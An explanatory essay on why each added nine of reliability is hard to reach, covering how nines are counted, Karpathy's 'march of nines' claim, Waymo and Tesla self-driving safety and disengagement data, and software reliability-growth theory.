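# Why each additional nine of reliability has been as hard to reach as the last

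## What a nine of reliability is, and what the claim says

In engineering, reliability is the chance that a system does its job without failing over a stated amount of use. Engineers who run large computer services express high reliability in "nines". A service that works 99 percent of the time has two nines, and one that works 99.9 percent of the time has three. People now also use nines in arguments about artificial intelligence. Self-driving cars and software agents (programs that use a language model to carry out many-step tasks on their own) quickly reached roughly 90 percent success, but each further improvement took years or has yet to arrive. A common explanation is the rule of thumb that every additional nine takes about as much work as the one before.

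### Counting nines

The error rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail. An opportunity can be a mile, a trip, a server request or a step in a computation, and an error rate is meaningless without its unit. Each nine is a tenfold cut in the error rate, so a system with error rate p has −log₁₀ p nines. An error rate of 0.01 gives two nines, and 0.005 (99.5 percent success) gives 2.3.

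Exposure is the amount of use or testing in which failures can appear, such as miles driven, hours run or tasks attempted. Mean time between failures is the average exposure between one failure and the next, which is the inverse of the failure rate. Despite its name, it can be measured in units other than time. A system that fails once in 1,000 attempts has a mean of 1,000 attempts between failures, and one more nine raises that to 10,000.

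| Nines | Success rate | Errors per million attempts | Mean attempts between failures | Downtime per year, if the unit is time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 100,000 | 10 | 36.5 days |
| 2 | 99% | 10,000 | 100 | 3.65 days |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 8.76 hours |
| 4 | 99.99% | 100 | 10,000 | 52.56 minutes |
| 5 | 99.999% | 10 | 100,000 | 5.26 minutes |

The success column barely changes after the second row, which misleads newcomers. Nielsen (2026), in *Can We Stop With the Uptime Percentages?*, compares these figures to earthquake magnitudes, where a small difference in the number means a large difference in the event. He would rather see the hours of disruption. GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for programmers, showed 98.31 percent uptime over 30 days, which sounds high but amounts to 12 hours of disruption.

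The number of nines a system has depends on the unit. A car that makes one error per 10,000 miles on average has an error rate of 0.0001 per mile, so it succeeds 99.99 percent of the time and has four nines. The chance of an error is ten times larger over a ten-mile trip, so the car completes 99.9 percent of its trips without an error and has three nines. The same car has seven nines per metre. It has none per year of 10,000 miles, since only about 37 percent of such years are free of errors. As long as errors are rare and independent, combining k units into one multiplies the error rate by k and removes log₁₀ k nines.

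This effect is most severe for software agents, because a task may take hundreds of steps. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026), a theoretical paper on how much human effort remains when people delegate work to AI, treats the steps as independent, so a task of E steps succeeds with probability p^E, where p is the probability that each step succeeds. A 100-step task succeeds 36.6 percent of the time if each step is 99 percent reliable, and 0.6 percent of the time if each step is 95 percent reliable. To complete 99 percent of such tasks, an agent would need about 99.99 percent reliability per step. Real steps are not fully independent, and an agent can recover from mistakes it notices, so these figures illustrate the arithmetic and do not measure any product.

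Even a web server's reliability can be measured by time or by requests. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of the company's book on site reliability engineering (its name for keeping large online services running), gives a 99.99 percent target in both units. Measured by time, the service may be down for 52.56 minutes a year. Measured by requests, a service that receives 2.5 million a day may fail 250 of them. Google prefers requests because its services run in many places at once and some part of them is nearly always up.

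When errors are already rare, by contrast, an additional nine is the same step in every unit, because a tenfold cut in errors per mile is also a tenfold cut per trip. A comparison between the third nine and the fourth therefore holds in any unit. A comparison with the first nine depends on the unit, because the unit determines when a system reached 90 percent. For example, a car that finishes 90 percent of its ten-mile trips is already at about 99 percent per mile.

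### Karpathy's claim

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, gave the rule its best-known form. In October 2025, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why it had taken a decade to get from good demonstrations to cars that drive themselves. Karpathy objected that the job was nowhere near done, then described a "march of nines", in which a demo that works 90 percent of the time is only the first nine, and a second, third, fourth and fifth have to follow. "Every single nine is a constant amount of work," he said. He said that during his five years or so at Tesla, the team went through "maybe three nines or two nines. I don't know what it is".

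Karpathy's wording is looser than many retellings. He spoke of work but did not say whether he meant engineers' hours, money or data, and he gave no unit for the 90 percent. His evidence is a first-hand recollection, which is valuable but comes without figures. He was also unsure between two nines and three, a tenfold difference in the error rate. Liang restates the rule as "roughly equal engineering effort" per nine but cites only Karpathy for it, so the paper adds no independent support.

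He also limited the claim, saying the gap between demo and product is wide where failures are too serious to tolerate. Driving fits that description, and so does production software, because one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people. Much casual programming with AI does not. Patel suggested ways in which software might differ from driving, such as the low cost of running another copy of a model. Karpathy partly agreed but still called self-driving "a very nice analogy".

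The claim that every nine takes the same work is more hopeful than it sounds, because a team working at a steady pace would then cut its error rate exponentially. Tesla's pace of two or three nines in five years means one nine every 1.7 to 2.5 years, or an error rate that halves every six to nine months. The difficulty is the number of nines remaining. Patel said human drivers make one mistake per 400,000 miles, without giving a source. He equated that with seven years of driving, though that would mean driving about 57,000 miles a year. Taken at face value, his figure is 5.6 nines per mile. The car's starting reliability of 90 percent was given without a unit. If it is per mile, the car would need 4.6 more nines, or eight to twelve years at Tesla's pace. If it is per ten-mile trip, the car would need 3.6 more, or six to nine years.

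Liang is more pessimistic, concluding from the same rule that as agents improve, the frequency with which people need to check on them will fall only logarithmically. The paper's own formula implies a much faster fall. If a person steps in whenever the chance of an unbroken run of good steps drops below 80 percent, the interval between checks is 2 steps at 90 percent reliability per step, 22 at 99 percent and 223 at 99.9 percent. Each nine makes the run about ten times longer, which is a good return if each takes the same effort to reach.

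### Three readings of "just as hard"

People who repeat the rule often mean different things by it. On the constant reading, each nine costs the same as the one before. On the doubling reading, each nine costs as much as all the earlier ones together, so that the total bill doubles every time. On the multiplying reading, each nine costs some multiple of the last, perhaps ten or a hundred times as much. If the first nine costs one unit, the totals are these:

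| Nines reached | Constant | Doubling | Multiplying, by 10 | Multiplying, by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 101 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 111 | 10,101 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 1,111 | 1,010,101 |
| 5 | 5 | 16 | 11,111 | 101,010,101 |

The constant and doubling readings agree up to two nines and are still close at three. Someone who has watched a project go through only two or three nines, as Karpathy had, could hardly use that experience to tell them apart. By the fifth nine, the total work under the doubling reading is more than three times the total under the constant one. Karpathy's words, "constant" and "the same amount", fit the constant reading.

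Google's remark fits the multiplying reading. Its engineers write that an incremental improvement in reliability "may cost 100x more than the previous increment". An increment need not be a whole nine, and they offer the hundredfold figure as a possibility, without data. They attribute the cost to spare machines that take over when others fail or go down for maintenance, and to the opportunity cost of having engineers reduce risk when they could be building features. Adding spare machines has little to do with finding and fixing faults. A spare server can replace a broken one, but if a driving program misreads a junction, a second copy will probably misread it too. The hundredfold figure is therefore weak evidence about learned systems, though it is a good reason not to treat constant cost per nine as a law of engineering.

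The same chapter shows why companies stop adding nines, whichever reading holds. For a service with $1 million in revenue and requests of equal value, going from 99.9 to 99.99 percent recovers 0.09 percent of revenue, or $900, and the next nine recovers $90. Each nine removes a tenth as many failures as the last, so even if every nine costs the same, the cost per avoided failure rises tenfold. Users may not notice the improvement either. Google observes that nobody using a smartphone that is 99 percent reliable can tell a service with four nines from one with five. This reasoning applies better to a search page than to a car, because the harm from a crash is unrelated to the fare.

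In *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy* (2026), Jason Gorman, who trains software developers, describes a forecasting mistake in which a team spends N years making a technology 90 percent reliable and assumes the remaining 10 percent will take another 0.1N years. In his experience of high-integrity software, the step from 90 to 99 percent is "just as hard as it was to get to 90%", and the step to 99.9 percent is "just as hard again". These phrases fit the constant reading most naturally, although "again" could also mean as hard as everything so far. By 1985 programmers had a similar joke, that the first 90 percent of the code takes the first 90 percent of the development time and the remaining 10 percent takes the other 90 percent. *Ninety-Ninety Rule*, a glossary entry, credits it to Tom Cargill of Bell Labs.

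A few lines later, Gorman writes that past a sweet spot where the cost of fixing bugs balances the cost of finding them, effort "rises exponentially towards infinity", and that 100 percent reliability cannot be reached. This is the multiplying reading, which is hard to reconcile with "just as hard".

Part of the conflict comes from the choice of axis. If every nine takes the same effort c, reaching a success rate R takes c × log₁₀(1/(1−R)), which goes to infinity as R approaches 100 percent. On a chart with percentages along the bottom, this looks like a wall, because the effort that first adds nine percentage points later adds 0.9, and then 0.09. Gorman's wall is real in that sense even if no nine is harder than the last. His further claim, that coding agents have an economic sweet spot with a human still in the loop, depends only on each nine being worth less than the last, not on the exponential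 rise in effort.

### Four units of effort

"Hard" has a unit too, and the answer changes with it. Effort towards a nine can mean any of four things:

- Repairs made: the number of faults that engineers find and fix. Karpathy's talk of "pockets of behavior that need patching" suggests that this is close to what he had in mind, and here a constant cost per nine is plausible.
- Exposure: the miles, hours or attempts in which failures can show themselves. Here the cost cannot be constant for a team that learns only from failures in ordinary use. At one failure per 1,000 attempts, a tester waits 1,000 attempts on average to see one; a nine later, the wait is 10,000.
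- Data or compute: the examples and processing that go into training a learned system. If the error rate follows a power law, falling in proportion to the resource raised to a negative exponent, every nine takes the same multiple of the resource. With an exponent of −0.5 that multiple is 100. With −0.25 it is 10,000.
- Calendar years: the time on the clock, which depends on how fast a company can increase the other three.

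The same project can therefore fit the constant reading in one unit and the multiplying reading in another. Suppose a car company has to make the same number of repairs for each nine, but has to drive ten times as many miles as it did for the last nine to find the faults. If its fleet drives ten times as far every two years, it gains a nine every two years, and its engineers will truthfully report that each nine has been as hard as the last. If the fleet's mileage then stops growing, the next nine takes far longer, even though it needs the same number of repairs.

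## Self-driving cars from the first demonstrations to driverless service

Self-driving cars have a long public record for checking Karpathy's rule. It begins with demonstrations, which give almost no error rates, followed by California's annual reports on test drives and then crash counts for driverless cars. Each source counts a different kind of failure, so the number of nines can jump when the source changes even if the cars stay the same.

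### Demonstrations and the first services

Karpathy told Patel that self-driving goes back to a truck that Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated in 1986. In 1995 a later Carnegie Mellon vehicle crossed the United States, and by the usual account it steered itself for about 98 percent of the way. That figure is a share of distance, not an error rate, so it can't be read as 1.7 nines of reliability. The other 2 percent could have been one long stretch of difficult road or hundreds of brief takeovers, which would mean very different numbers of failures per mile. The figure also covers only steering.

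Google began its own project in 2009. Around 2014 a friend who worked there took Karpathy for a drive around Palo Alto, and the car made no mistakes. He concluded that a product was very close. A single perfect ride is weak evidence, though, because a car that fails on half its rides has an even chance of giving one. Being 95 percent sure that the car completes at least nine rides in ten would take 29 flawless rides in a row.

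A writer for Understanding Robots repeated the experiment in San Francisco in 2026, taking three rides with Waymo (the company that grew out of Google's project) and one each with Tesla and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. All five rides were basically flawless, and the only slip came when the Zoox car backed up about 100 feet to get around a road sign. The writer argues that passengers should no longer expect a mistake even in 100 typical rides. A ride in 2026 therefore feels much like Karpathy's in 2014, and passengers cannot tell from the ride how many nines of reliability separate the two.

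Waymo moved most of its fleet to Arizona in 2017 and opened a commercial taxi service there at the end of 2018, though a Verge report copied on techyes says it went live only "sort of". Driverless service for the public started in Phoenix in 2020, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers. IIHS dates the later openings to 2022 in San Francisco, 2023 in Los Angeles and 2024, on a limited scale, in Austin. Public rides without a driver began eleven years after Google's project started, and companies across the industry missed launch dates during that time.

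Driverless service then grew quickly. Waymo's cars drove 74,000 miles without a driver in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024. In September 2026, the company's busiest month in California, they completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state, according to state filings reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

### California's disengagement reports

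California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to report each year how far the cars drove and how often they disengaged, meaning that the technology failed or the test driver took over. Claims Journal (2020) called the reports the only standardized measure of the technology available to the American public. The table gives Waymo's disengagement rate for five of those years.

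| Year | Miles per disengagement | Nines per mile | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,600 | 3.7 | Most of the fleet had moved to Arizona |
| 2018 | 11,017 | 4.0 | 1.26 million test miles |
| 2020 | about 30,300 | 4.5 | 21 disengagements in the whole year |
| 2021 | about 7,900 | 3.9 | 292 disengagements, after Waymo introduced a new vehicle |
| 2025 | 19,234 | 4.3 | 174 disengagements in 3.35 million test miles |

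The 2017 figure comes from Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019), and the 2018 test mileage from Automotive Fleet. The 2020 and 2021 figures are calculated from the rates per 1,000 miles in another Verge report copied on techyes. That article gives 7,200 miles for 2021, which does not match its rate of 0.126 per 1,000. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, published the 2025 figures.

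Waymo's pace of gaining nines depends almost entirely on which years one compares. It was one nine every four years from 2017 to 2020, one every 15 years from 2017 to 2025, and one every 29 years from 2018 to 2025. Someone who compared 2020 with 2025 would conclude that the cars had become worse.

The drop in 2021 is too large to be chance. With only 21 disengagements in 2020, the true figure for that year could plausibly be anywhere from 20,000 to 49,000 miles per disengagement, but the 2021 figure was 7,900. Waymo attributed the drop to its new vehicle. The series therefore does not follow a single system as it matures, and a change of hardware can lower reported reliability by more than half a nine.

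Each company also decides for itself what counts as a disengagement, according to The Robot Report. Test drivers follow their employer's instructions on when to take over, so a company that wants them to act at the first doubt will report more disengagements than one that lets the car continue, even if the software is identical. The count also includes harmless glitches and narrowly avoided collisions alike. Most of Waymo's disengagements in 2016 came from "software glitches", and others came from perception errors, unwanted manoeuvres and reckless road users, according to a Verge report copied on techyes.

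By 2021, Waymo and Cruise, a rival that General Motors owned, were calling the reports misleading, according to The Robot Report. Two years earlier, Waymo had presented its improved rate for 2018 as a sign that its cars were getting better at rare situations.

Miles per disengagement is also a poor measure for comparing companies. Zoox reported 60,682 miles per disengagement for 2025, three times Waymo's figure, but this was based on only 20 disengagements, and its public rides in San Francisco start at one storefront and end at one of a dozen or so chosen destinations. Cruise improved from 12,221 miles in 2019 (according to a Verge report copied on thevergetoday) to 28,520 in 2020, and claimed more than 60,000 for the second half of 2020. But in 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and the company ended driverless operation that October.

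The reports are also much less relevant now because they cover only cars under testing permits. All companies together drove 4.5 million test miles in the year to November 2024, less than half the previous year's total (California DMV, *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders*, 2025). The total passed 9 million again a year later (California DMV, 2026). Waymo drove 3.35 million of those miles, and its driverless fleet now covers more than that every week.

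### What Waymo reports about its driverless cars

Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, along with crash counts that anyone can check against federal filings. The total was 7.14 million miles at the end of October 2023, according to a paper by the company's own researchers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. It reached 127 million by September 2025 (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2025), 220 million by March 2026 (EVwire) and 271.3 million through June 2026, though Understanding Robots dates a similar figure to July. The total grew 38-fold in 32 months, or roughly tenfold every 20 months.

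The company compares its crash rates with a human benchmark for the same cities. The table adds the number of nines per mile that each rate implies.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo's reduction | Nines per mile, Waymo | Nines per mile, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury reported | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 6.5 | 5.8 |
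| Airbag deployed in the Waymo or benchmark vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 8.0 | 6.7 |

By these figures, Waymo is about three quarters of a nine better than human drivers on injuries and 1.3 nines better on serious injuries. The serious-injury estimate is the least certain because it rests on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. Chance could have shifted so small a count, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent.

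Waymo's researchers build the benchmark from police crash records and government estimates of traffic. Kristofer Kusano, a senior staff researcher at the company, said in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026) that the team includes only passenger vehicles on surface streets, not freeways, in the areas where Waymo operates. The team then gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since dense districts have more crashes.

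A crash in police data involves 1.8 vehicles on average, while Waymo's count includes only its own cars. The researchers therefore count crashed vehicles for human drivers. In national data for 2022, this raises the human rate from 1.9 crashes to 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so comparing Waymo's rate with the human crash rate would make human drivers look much safer than they are. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues applied the method to 56.7 million miles in the peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*.

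The final adjustment, for unreported crashes, matters more. Federal researchers estimate that people fail to report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo's team raises the injury benchmark. Without that step, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82 to about 74 percent. The team makes no such correction for airbags or serious injuries, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are in those rows.

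Other features of the comparison favour Waymo or could favour either side. Hubbard found that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, so fewer people are in the car to be hurt. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and cannot adjust for the time of day. None of the cities gets much snow. When Waymo cannot obtain a police report, it marks the crash as unknown in the serious-injury category. That category counts only three crashes, so one or two unknown cases could change the result.

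The size of Waymo's advantage also varies by city, mostly because of differences between human drivers. Waymo's injury rate is similar in Phoenix (0.56 per million miles) and San Francisco (0.67), but the human rate is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate is therefore 71 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 90 percent lower in San Francisco.

Waymo has reduced some types of crash much more than others. Its cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. Rear-end crashes now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. If other drivers cause most of them, better software can prevent only some, and the next nine in avoiding injury crashes could be harder to reach for reasons that have little to do with the software.

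Crash rates also leave out failures that hurt nobody, such as Waymo cars driving past stopped school buses. They do not count the times a remote employee helps a car with a confusing scene, either. Karpathy suspects people help in this way more than passengers realize, though he told Patel he did not know the specifics of Waymo's system.

### What outside researchers found

The most thorough independent study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from IIHS. It uses crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, and excluding those that took place off public roads, involved a car under manual control or were not really crashes left 736.

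The researchers read the description of every crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22 percent. Of those crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver, which had driven about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. For injury crashes the reduction was 81 percent, close to Waymo's own figure of 82 percent, even though the researchers used a different method and made no assumption about how many crashes people leave unreported.

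The researchers also judged that Waymo's car was the primary contributor in five of the 64 crashes and possibly in another five. Counting all ten gives one such crash per 5 million miles. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40 percent less often.

The researchers assessed the crashes independently but relied on Waymo for its mileage. No other company published enough mileage for them to calculate a rate. Their judgments are subjective, and companies had redacted parts of nearly all the crash descriptions. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or lower, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes, so Waymo's cars and human drivers may have been driving on different streets. About half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty. Teoh and colleagues add that a lower crash rate than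 that of human drivers does not by itself make a system safe.

Their yearly figures are the closest thing to an independent trend. Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but those rates are based on 16 and 47 crashes, so the difference could easily be chance. The earlier years had too few crashes to show a trend, with one in 2021 and none in 2022.

*L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) shows a far more dramatic trend, with Waymo's reported crashes falling from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. That is a whole nine in three years, but the reporting rules changed in between. Until June 2025 companies had to report any physical contact, and since then the regulator has applied damage thresholds closer to those for human drivers. Most of the incidents that Teoh and colleagues examined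 were too minor for a person to report, so the new rules alone could account for much of the improvement. The newspaper's 2023 rate is more than 30 times the one Teoh and colleagues found for that year, which shows how much the definition of a crash matters.

Fatal crashes are too rare to show whether Waymo's cars have fewer of them than human drivers do. The human drivers in the IIHS data were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, and at that rate they would have had about six over Waymo's 271 million miles. The Los Angeles Times lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas, and Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatalities. Matthew Raifman, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, told the newspaper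 that the cars are probably safer than people in most conditions, but only "within the context of where the AVs are allowed to operate today".

### Tesla's driverless service

Tesla runs two systems that people often confuse. Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is software for customers' cars, and the owner must watch the road. Robotaxi is a ride service, and it is the only one of the two that produces driverless miles, because some of its cars have no human supervisor on board.

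Tesla began driverless rides in Austin in January 2026 with a handful of cars, according to Understanding Robots, and had about 25 in Texas by April. It had registered 181 Model Y cars for the service in the state by the end of July and 578 vehicles by the autumn, but many of these may still carry a human monitor. At least 158 are Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. In California, every Tesla robotaxi still has a safety driver.

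Tesla's Austin service operates in a narrow range of conditions. In October, the company moved its closing time from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m., and its chief executive, Elon Musk, explained the limit by saying that Tesla was working on avoiding pets that are hard to see in the dark. Because the service stops overnight, it has not yet operated in some of the conditions that would lower its average reliability.

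Tesla's main safety claim is that its cars caused no injuries in more than 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026. Tesla published the figure in its own report of 21 October, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, which the outlet wrote with AI and then edited. The figure excludes miles driven with a safety monitor on board or in Cybercab test cars that have steering wheels.

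If accurate, the claim is informative but limited evidence of safety. At the human injury rate that Waymo uses for Austin, 3.25 per million miles, human drivers would have about ten injury crashes over that distance, so zero would be a good result. At Waymo's own Austin rate of 0.52, the expected number is 1.6, and a fleet exactly as safe as Waymo's would have no injury crashes about one time in five. Zero injuries can establish only that the rate is below about one per million miles, or roughly six nines per mile. The comparison with these rates also favors Tesla, because its cars drive at low speeds.

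NHTSA's file on automated driving held 43 Tesla robotaxi crash reports by the autumn, up from 22 in July. The median speed before impact was 1 mph, and the highest was 29 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*. Dividing the 43 reports by 3.11 million miles would not give a valid crash rate, because the reports include cars with monitors and the mileage does not.

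Most of the outside evidence on Tesla's supervised software comes from critics and regulators. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of the company, uses federal filings to argue that crashes are rising faster than miles, both for customers' cars and for robotaxis. It counts 414 crashes with airbag deployments off the highway in the first nine months of 2026, up 186 percent from the year before, and 536 on highways, up 160 percent. City driving rose from 36 to 42 percent of the software's miles, and since city streets are harder, that shift could explain part of any rise in the overall crash rate. Tesla, by contrast, claims that customers using the software have far fewer major collisions than human drivers.

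Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three further deadly US crashes in which a Tesla driver-assistance system was reportedly on. Redactions in the federal records make it hard for outsiders to judge what role the software played. Tesla owners also log their own interventions on volunteer websites, but the participants are self-selected and decide for themselves what counts as an intervention, so the logs have the same main defects as California's reports.

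Nobody outside Tesla can yet calculate a trend for its driverless cars. That would require mileage by month and city, separated into monitored and unmonitored driving, and a count of how often remote operators step in. Motorhead found five such interventions in the crash reports, which leave out every intervention that prevented a crash.

### How many nines in how many years

The table lists the changes that have two dated or sequential rates in the same unit. The last column shows how long a full nine would take at the same pace.

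| Company and measure | Period | Change in rate | Nines gained | Years per nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, disengagements in California | 2017 to 2025 | One per 5,600 miles to one per 19,234 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Cruise, disengagements in California | 2019 to 2020 | One per 12,221 miles to one per 28,520 | 0.4 | 3 |
| Waymo, all reported crashes | 2023 to 2026 | 57 per million miles to under 6 | 1.0 | 3 |
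| Waymo, crashes a person would report (IIHS) | 2023 to 2024 | 1.75 per million miles to 1.18 | 0.2 | 6 |
| Waymo, crashes with an airbag deployment | First 71 million driverless miles to next 200 million | 0.48 per million miles to 0.22 | 0.3 | 4 |

The airbag figures are probably the best of these. Waymo's safety page lists 34 such crashes at 71.1 million miles and implies about 79 at 271.3 million. Companies had to report airbag crashes both before and after the rules changed in 2025. The human benchmark barely moved between the two dates (1.65 against 1.61), which suggests that the streets did not become much easier or harder on average. The later miles came, on average, a little over a year after the earlier ones.

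With so few crashes, the true pace could be anywhere from one nine every two and a half years to one every ten years, and the estimate assumes that Waymo has not changed how it counts. The rate of injury crashes has not improved over a longer period. Waymo had 0.41 injury crashes per million miles through October 2023 and has 0.67 now, though the earlier figure is based on about three crashes and the cars have since spread to places where people crash more often.

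Karpathy recalled gaining two or three nines in five years at Tesla, which is faster than any pace in the table, and no public series exists to check it against. He was describing an earlier stage of development, when the most common faults had not yet been fixed, and he may have been using a different unit. The decades before California's reports have no common unit, so nobody can say how many nines separate the 1986 truck from the 2014 Google car.

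Karpathy's rule is about work, but these records measure only time and miles. Waymo's driverless mileage grew tenfold about every 20 months, while its airbag crash rate was on course to fall tenfold in about four years.

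## Finding and fixing faults: why each nine needs ten times the testing

Whether one nine in about four years is little progress for Waymo's fast-growing mileage depends on how testing improves reliability. Software engineers worked this out in the 1980s and 1990s for programs much simpler than a self-driving car. In the process they call reliability growth, a system runs until it fails, engineers trace the failure to a fault and repair it, and the system then fails less often.

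A fault here is a defect that causes a failure whenever a particular kind of situation arises. Engineers can't fix a fault until it shows up, which happens within hours if the situation is common but can take years if it is rare.

### The most that one fault can still contribute

In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996), Bishop and Bloomfield calculated how much an undiscovered fault can still add to a program's failure rate after a given amount of use. They assumed that the conditions of use stay the same, that engineers remove each fault the first time it causes a failure, and that removing one fault does not affect the others.

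Suppose a fault causes r failures per hour on average, so that r = 0.001 means one failure per 1,000 hours. Failures arrive at random, so the chance that the fault has caused none after t hours is e^(−rt), where e ≈ 2.718. If engineers remove the fault after its first failure, it adds r to the system's failure rate until then and nothing afterwards, so its expected contribution after t hours is r × e^(−rt).

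This quantity is tiny for frequent faults, because testing has almost certainly exposed them, and for very rare faults, because they hardly ever cause a failure. It peaks in between, at r = 1/t, where its derivative, e^(−rt) × (1 − rt), is zero. After 1,000 hours of testing, the fault with the largest expected contribution is therefore one that causes a failure about once per 1,000 hours. That contribution is 1/(e × t), or about 0.37 divided by the hours of testing.

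The table follows five faults, each ten times rarer than the one above it.

| Failures per million hours while the fault is present | Expected contribution after 1,000 hours of testing | Expected contribution after 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 90 | 37 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All five together | 470 | 47 |

Ten times the testing cuts the total failure rate tenfold, and over the extra 9,000 hours engineers repair one fault on average.

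No fault can contribute more than 1/(e × t) to the failure rate after t hours, so N faults can contribute at most N/(e × t). To use Bishop and Bloomfield's limit, engineers need to estimate how many faults a program has, which they can do from its length, but they don't need to know how rare each fault is. A program released with 100 faults fails at most 0.037 times per hour after 1,000 hours, and at most 0.0037 times per hour after 10,000. The limit is deliberately pessimistic, and a real program can fail much less often.

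### Why the spread of rarities matters

A program with 100 faults that each cause one failure per 1,000 hours starts with a failure rate of 0.1 per hour. As faults are found and fixed, the expected rate falls as e^(−t/1000), or tenfold every 2,300 hours. The first and second nines each take 2,300 hours of testing, but the first requires about 90 repairs and the second about nine, leaving roughly one fault. The program's expected failure rate equals the limit at 1,000 hours but is about 800 times below it at 10,000 hours.

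Real faults differ in how often they cause failures. Suppose they are spread evenly over orders of magnitude, so that as many faults each cause a failure once every 100 to 1,000 hours as once every 1,000 to 10,000 hours. The density of faults at failure rate r is then k/r, where k is a constant that describes how many faults there are. The number of faults between any rate and ten times that rate is k × ln 10, or about 2.3k.

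The system's failure rate after t hours is the integral, over all values of r, of the density k/r times each fault's expected contribution, r × e^(−rt). The factors of r cancel, leaving k times the integral of e^(−rt), which is k/t. The number of failures between t and 10t hours is the integral of k/t over that period, which is again 2.3k. If every failure leads to a repair, nines are equally hard in the sense that each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes the same number of repairs and ten times the exposure.

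With k = 5, the figures are these:

| Total hours of testing | Failures per hour | Mean hours between failures | Further hours since the previous row | Repairs since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 200 | | |
| 10,000 | 0.0005 | 2,000 | 9,000 | 11.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.00005 | 20,000 | 90,000 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000005 | 200,000 | 900,000 | 11.5 |

On one machine that runs day and night, the 11 or 12 repairs in the second row take about a year to collect, those in the third ten years, and those in the fourth a century.

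Bishop and Bloomfield call the even spread the best case because they rank programs by how they look at their worst moment. After 1,000 hours, the 100 identical faults cause 0.037 failures per hour, while 100 faults spread evenly over five orders of magnitude cause only 0.0087. By 4,000 hours the program with identical faults has the lower failure rate, and from then on it improves much faster. The even spread is only an approximation, since any real program has a finite number of faults. Once testing has gone well past the rarest of them, the failure rate drops faster than k/t.

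### Why faults differ so much in rarity

Each decision a program makes sends it down one branch of its code. If an instruction runs only when ten successive decisions each go a particular way, and each does so half the time, it runs about once in 1,000 attempts. A fault there causes failures about a thousandth as often as the same fault in code that always runs. Driving may produce rare situations in a similar way, since a lane closure at night in heavy rain requires three conditions at once.

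Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, simulated such trees of decisions with random odds at each branch. With enough branches, the rates at which different pieces of code ran came close to a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten. They also measured a European Space Agency program of about 10,000 lines that calculates settings for antenna arrays. The rates at which its pieces of code ran fitted the curve well, although more of them than expected lay in the middle. The failure rates of its known faults also varied over several orders of magnitude. These measurements support the mechanism, but they cover only one program and 28 faults, so they don't settle how general it is.

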